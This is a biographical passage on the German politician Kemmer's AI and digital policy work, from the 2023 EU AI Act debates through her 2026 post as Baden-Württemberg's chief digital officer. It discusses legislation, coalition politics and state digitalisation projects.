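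In her speech Kemmer called the government's record in the negotiations disappointing, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023). She wanted a framework for key technologies that "does not prevent them but offers enough freedom". She said many well-known AI companies and researchers had already announced that they would leave if the Act went too far. She also said start-ups and smaller companies needed rules they could follow in practice, because they had no large legal departments to deal with the bureaucracy. Kemmer had made the same argument in 2021 and was now applying it to an actual law. Her point about legal departments is a good one, since compliance costs are a greater burden for small companies. The threat to leave is weaker evidence, because companies have a strong incentive to make it while a law is still under negotiation.

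She also heckled often, and her interjections are more specific than the Bundestag's summary of her speech. When an SPD speaker described the wider research exemption, Kemmer called out that it made sense. She confirmed that her group wanted to leave copyright to the existing directive. When Tabea Rößner of the Greens called demands for deregulation anachronistic, Kemmer objected, "No! The right regulation!" So neither she nor her group rejected the Act as such.

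Supporters of stricter rules responded to most of these arguments. Parsa Marvi of the SPD pointed out that OpenAI had also started as a non-profit research organisation, and asked how a broad research exemption would deal with a developer that later dominates the market. Rößner said that common standards give companies legal certainty, which many of them were asking for. She also cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had used AI and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. The scandal is directly relevant to the fundamental rights assessment that the CDU/CSU wanted to delete.

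Petra Sitte of the Left argued that the draft asked more of schools, public offices and charities that build on large technology companies' models than of the companies themselves. Kemmer called this nonsense. The motion did address a version of the problem, since its stated aim was to enable buyers of a model to meet their own duties under the Act. But if smaller developers need not document their models, their customers have the same difficulty as before, and the group did not explain how those customers would manage.

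In the digital committee in November, Rößner added that the CDU/CSU was inconsistent on enforcement because it wanted every member state to apply the Act in the same way but opposed large new authorities in Brussels to ensure this. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left objected to exempting systems that target job advertisements from the high-risk rules, as researchers had already found risks of discrimination in them.

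By then the government had moved towards the CDU/CSU's position on foundation models. Reinhard Brandl, who presented the motion in the committee, cited press reports that Germany had joined France in resisting stronger regulation of them. Anna Christmann, by now the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, said the government wanted transparency rules for developing models, with the main duties applying to their use. Kemmer's October complaint about the government's record was therefore partly out of date within five weeks.

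Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, according to the SPD-Fraktion's *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet* (2023). The final Act places stricter duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, which resembles the graduated approach the CDU/CSU wanted. But smaller developers also have to document their models, with exceptions for open-source ones, and the copyright duties stayed in. There is no good reason to credit the motion with the result, because the government and France were pushing in a similar direction and had far more influence.

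### Catastrophic risk and AI safety institutes

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. That November the United Kingdom held the first international summit on AI safety, and the British and American governments announced institutes to test advanced models. The Bundestag's summary of Kemmer's October speech contains no mention of these developments or of loss of control over AI.

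Kemmer's closest thing to a statement on extinction risk is another interjection from that debate. Theurer had said that one need not go as far as the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned in 2014 that AI could mean the end of humanity, or the historian Yuval Harari, who feared it could destroy what makes us human. Kemmer called out, "Even the FDP is only negative!" Jarzombek had already shouted several times that Rößner's speech was only negative, so Kemmer was probably continuing his joke. The heckle shows some impatience with talk of danger, but it would be unfair to treat it as her considered view.

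The group's texts do not fill the gap. The dangers in the position paper are dependence on American suppliers and leaks of internal information. In the motion on the AI Act, the group saw foundation models above all as the part of AI with the greatest potential for innovation.

The digital committee, of which Kemmer was a listed member, discussed the London summit on 15 November. Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked whether Germany would set up a safety institute like those in Britain and America. Daniela Kluckert, the FDP state secretary who had chaired the inquiry commission's mobility group, replied that the government had no such plans. Catarina dos Santos-Wintz of the CDU/CSU asked whether the government had been dissatisfied with anything at the summit besides its treatment of AI's opportunities. She also asked about a separate safety statement that China had apparently not signed.

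## Deputy group leader in Berlin and digital chief in Stuttgart, 2025–2026

After more than three years in opposition, during which the majority voted down their motions, the CDU and CSU won the federal election of February 2025 and formed a government with the SPD. In the coalition talks that March, Kemmer negotiated for the CDU/CSU in the working group on digital policy. Manuel Hagel led the group for the CDU, Reinhard Brandl for the CSU and Armand Zorn for the SPD.

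In the coalition agreement, *Verantwortung für Deutschland*, the parties promised heavy investment in cloud and AI infrastructure, including a programme for 100,000 GPUs, the processors developers use to train large AI models. They wanted at least one of the EU's planned "AI gigafactories" for Germany. They also agreed to reduce the burden of the EU AI Act on business and to set up a federal ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation.

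In 2023 the CDU/CSU had focused on computing power and lighter rules. The coalition now wanted to build large new capacity for AI rather than only expand existing supercomputing centres. Kemmer was one of many negotiators and did not lead her side, so the agreement is poor evidence of her own influence.

### Deputy leader of the CDU/CSU group

That spring Kemmer became a deputy leader of the parliamentary group. Her CV gives the start date as April 2025, but May is more likely. Jens Spahn, under whom she served, took over the group only at the start of May, when Friedrich Merz became chancellor, and the Schwäbische Zeitung, a regional newspaper, reported her new job on 13 May.

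The CDU/CSU group has about a dozen deputy leaders, each overseeing several policy fields. In each field, a working group of committee members does the detailed work, led by a spokesperson. The deputy leader keeps these working groups in line with the leadership and negotiates with the coalition partner when the two parliamentary groups want to change a government bill. An Obfrau has a similar role within one committee but less authority over colleagues.

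Kemmer's portfolio covered research, technology, space, digital policy and state modernisation. It matched two federal ministries, the research ministry under Dorothee Bär of the CSU and the new digital ministry under Karsten Wildberger, whom the CDU had nominated. She now had to find majorities for these ministers' plans. In the digital and research committees she was only a substitute member, who votes when a full member is absent. Her work became less visible even though her rank had risen, because a deputy leader settles most things before a committee votes.

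The largest AI question of these months was whether to loosen the EU AI Act before most of it applied. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments in its *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025). They would postpone the duties for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, until technical standards were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The postponement would give companies time to learn what the law requires but leave people without its protections for longer.

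The proposal was consistent with the coalition's promise to reduce the Act's burdens and with Kemmer's 2023 comments about small companies, but it is unclear whether she pressed for the delay herself.

### The German implementing law

The AI Act applies directly in Germany, but each member state must decide which authorities enforce it. The government's bill, printed paper 21/4594, gave the role of central supervisor and contact point to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already regulates energy and telecommunications networks. But the financial regulator BaFin and other specialised authorities keep their own fields, and the states name authorities for their own public bodies. The bill also provided for a complaints office, a "sandbox" where start-ups can test applications before selling them, and an independent chamber within the agency for sensitive uses such as policing.

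Member states were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. The Bundestag first debated the bill on 20 March 2026 and held a hearing three days later, according to its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The Greens complained that they had already urged the government to act in October 2025. The delay is partly the fault of the previous coalition, which collapsed in November 2024, but most of it occurred while Kemmer oversaw digital policy for the largest governing group.

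The first debate and the hearing took place while she was deputy leader, so she would normally have had a say in her group's position. But Marvin Schulz was the group's rapporteur on the bill, and the committee adopted its changes on 10 June, almost three weeks after she left the Bundestag. She may have helped prepare the changes, but the committee's report does not mention her.

The coalition's amendments gave the agency's coordination centre a more active role, including training and testing recommendations for other authorities. They added a joint committee of federal and state authorities so that the Act would be interpreted in much the same way across Germany. The government must review the supervisory structure within 18 months and again within three years, consulting companies, consumer groups and others for the second review. The amendments also created a non-public register of high-risk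 AI in critical infrastructure.

In the digital committee the CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the amended bill, the AfD and Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. The opposition's objections pointed in different directions:

- The AfD called the new structure a bureaucratic monster. It counted 43 new posts at the agency and 49 million euros in extra costs a year, with responsibility spread over six federal and 16 state authorities.
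- The Greens thought supervision too weak and short of staff, and saw too little protection for fundamental rights.
- The Left welcomed the overdue supervision but doubted that the new chamber would be independent, because the agency's leadership would also run it.

The CDU/CSU replied that the bill used existing structures and created no new bureaucracy, and that the amendments would relieve those least able to cope with paperwork. The SPD pointed to the early review and to half-yearly consultations with researchers and civil society. Neither reply really answers the Left's objection about who controls the chamber. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, announced the final debate and vote for 11 June. The coalition had a majority in the Bundestag, so the bill was almost certain to pass.

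By then Kemmer was working for the government of Baden-Württemberg, one of the states that have to do extra work under the arrangement. According to the AfD, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, had criticised duplicate structures and fragmentation, and the federal government had refused to compensate the states for this work.

### Supervisory and advisory seats

Kemmer also sat on several bodies concerned with research or technology. Her CV of February 2026 lists these five seats as current:

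| Body | Kemmer's seat | What the body does |
|---|---|---|
| SPRIND | Supervisory board, from September 2020 | Funds projects that could lead to radically new technologies |
| Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft | Senate, from January 2026 | Runs institutes for applied research, including AI; the senate elects its executive board |
| Federal Network Agency | Advisory council, from November 2025 | Regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways; the council advises it and proposes its president |
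| Agora Digitale Transformation | Council, from October 2025 | Think tank for digital policy |
| German Israeli Health Forum for Artificial Intelligence | Board of trustees, from February 2022 | Connects people working on medical AI in the two countries |

Her seats at SPRIND and Fraunhofer mattered most for AI research. Members of parliament often hold such seats, which help them learn early what researchers need. The drawback is that Kemmer was helping to oversee organisations whose public funding also fell within her portfolio. The network agency was about to become the AI supervisor, but its council's title covers only the older fields, so the council is less relevant to AI than it sounds.

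Her seat on the council should have ended in May 2026, because the Bundestag fills its half with its own members. It is less certain whether she kept the other four positions, since the think tank and the health forum, at least, do not obviously require a sitting member of parliament.

Kemmer has also chaired the CDU's federal expert committee on the digital and modern state since December 2025. It is a party body, so this role did not depend on her seat either. Such committees draft positions for the party leadership. These positions can shape a manifesto, but they do not bind the parliamentary group or CDU ministers.

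### From the Bundestag to Stuttgart

Baden-Württemberg elected a new state parliament on 8 March 2026 (Innenministerium Baden-Württemberg, *Vorläufiges Ergebnis der Wahl zum 18. Landtag von Baden-Württemberg*, 2026). The Greens won 30.2 per cent and the CDU 29.7 per cent, with 56 seats each. The two parties agreed to continue governing together under Cem Özdemir of the Greens. Kemmer and Lena Schwelling of the Greens led the working group on digitalisation in the coalition talks, so Kemmer helped negotiate the terms of the job she then took.

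Südwestrundfunk, the regional public broadcaster, reported her appointment around 9 May, when both parties approved the coalition agreement. Hagel, who had led the CDU side of the digital working group in Berlin a year earlier, became interior minister on 13 May and was also given responsibility for digitalisation and Europe. Kemmer left the Bundestag on 21 May. Christoph Naser of the CDU took her seat, but not the direct mandate for Ulm.

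Her official title is "Chief Digital Officer der Landesregierung" (of the state government). Some reports call her chief information officer, because the post combines both roles. She is not a member of the government, so she has no vote in cabinet, and she works under Hagel. Özdemir does not name her among the ministers and state secretaries in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Plenarprotokoll 18/3* (2026), and the interior ministry's political state secretary is Cornelia von Loga. Her predecessor, Stefan Krebs, held the senior civil service rank of Ministerialdirektor, according to the Innenministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Organigramm* (2024). Kemmer may well have the same rank, but her title does not specify it.

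### Powers and limits of the post

For the first time in her career, Kemmer is responsible for carrying out projects. The *Koalitionsvertrag* (Grüne und CDU Baden-Württemberg, 2026) gives the chief digital officer overall responsibility for the state's digital and IT strategies. Her ministry runs administration-wide projects, including electronic files, online services and the state's AI strategy. It also distributes project money based on criteria such as how advanced a project is and whether the law requires it.

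The other ministries keep their specialised systems and daily operations, and each has its own chief digital officer. This arrangement dates from 2022 and had already drawn criticism. In a motion of November 2024, the SPD state parliament members Hoffmann, Binder and colleagues (2024) asked which standardised processes between ministries it had produced, and what use it had beyond sending a signal. The new coalition kept the officers but wants tighter central control and common technical standards, which could solve the problem if the other ministries cooperate.

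The coalition's division of work sets two further limits. Özdemir's office took the lead on state modernisation, although the parties had written that modernisation and digitalisation go hand in hand. In Berlin, Kemmer had overseen both. The state's best-known AI project, the IPAI innovation park in Heilbronn, falls under the economics ministry. The state is contributing up to 50 million euros and hopes for about 5,000 jobs in and around the park.

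### The starting point in 2026

Bitkom's *Länderindex 2026*, a comparison of the 16 German states, ranked Baden-Württemberg fifth overall, down one place. The state came third for its digital economy, ninth for governance and administration (down four places), and twelfth for digital infrastructure.

The figures on online services are worse. Baden-Württemberg had implemented 37 per cent of what the federal online access law requires, five points more than in 2024 but below the average of about 40 per cent and less than every other state except Brandenburg. Only 10 per cent of residents were very satisfied with applying for public services online, compared with 14 per cent nationally. The interior ministry's contribution to the state's profile dates from February 2026, three months before Kemmer started, so the index describes the situation she inherited. The CDU also held the interior ministry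 under the previous coalition, so her party bears some responsibility for the result.

### Plans and first results

The coalition's main technical project is the "BW-Stack", a set of components for logging in, paying and exchanging data that the state and its municipalities would share. Authorities would no longer ask people for information that the state already has, and people could see online which authorities have looked at their data. The state's IT agency, BITBW, is to take over most of the state's data centres by 2028.

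The coalition also wants to use AI throughout the state administration. Officials would receive AI-assisted training, and the state would test whether AI can make a first assessment of how well a draft law suits digital administration. Standard procedures would run automatically, and people would receive some benefits without applying. The AI inquiry commission's objection to neural networks in discretionary decisions is weaker for standard procedures, because officials have no discretion in them.

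The clearest result so far concerns MEDI:CUS, a project that Kemmer took over. It is a cloud platform meant to connect hospitals and other medical institutions and eventually to make patient data available for care and research. On 18 September 2026, university hospitals, other clinics, the state's hospital association and four universities founded an association that will take over strategic control of the platform in 2027. A company owned by the new association is to operate it.

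In the Innenministerium Baden-Württemberg's *MEDI:CUS-Plattform wird zukunftsfest aufgestellt* (2026), Kemmer called the state a national pioneer and said it could carry out plans as well as draw them up. Founding the association gave the project an organisation to continue it, but the shared use of patient data is still an aim, and most of the earlier work took place before she arrived. The state's honorary membership in the association goes to the health ministry.

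Kemmer was also announced as a speaker at the LÄND of GovTech conference in Karlsruhe on 30 September. Hradezky's invitation also lists the federal official in charge of the "Deutschland-Stack", the national counterpart to the BW-Stack, and Parsa Marvi, the SPD member who had argued against the CDU/CSU's AI Act motion in 2023. The conference may help the state coordinate with Berlin.

In November the Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Schutzschirm gegen Cyberangriffe* reported plans to strengthen the state's cyber defence after a series of high-profile hacking attacks. The coalition had promised this in May. The interior ministry is responsible for cyber defence, though Kemmer's role in the plans is unclear.

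Online services will probably be the fairest test of her work. In August, the Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Digitalchefin des Landes will Behördengänge so einfach machen wie Online-Banking* reported that she wanted dealing with the authorities to be as easy as online banking and was convinced that progress would begin in 2027. The coalition intends to measure how many people use each service as well as whether it is technically available. This is a stricter standard than the one behind Bitkom's 37 per cent, since a service can be online but too awkward for most people to use.
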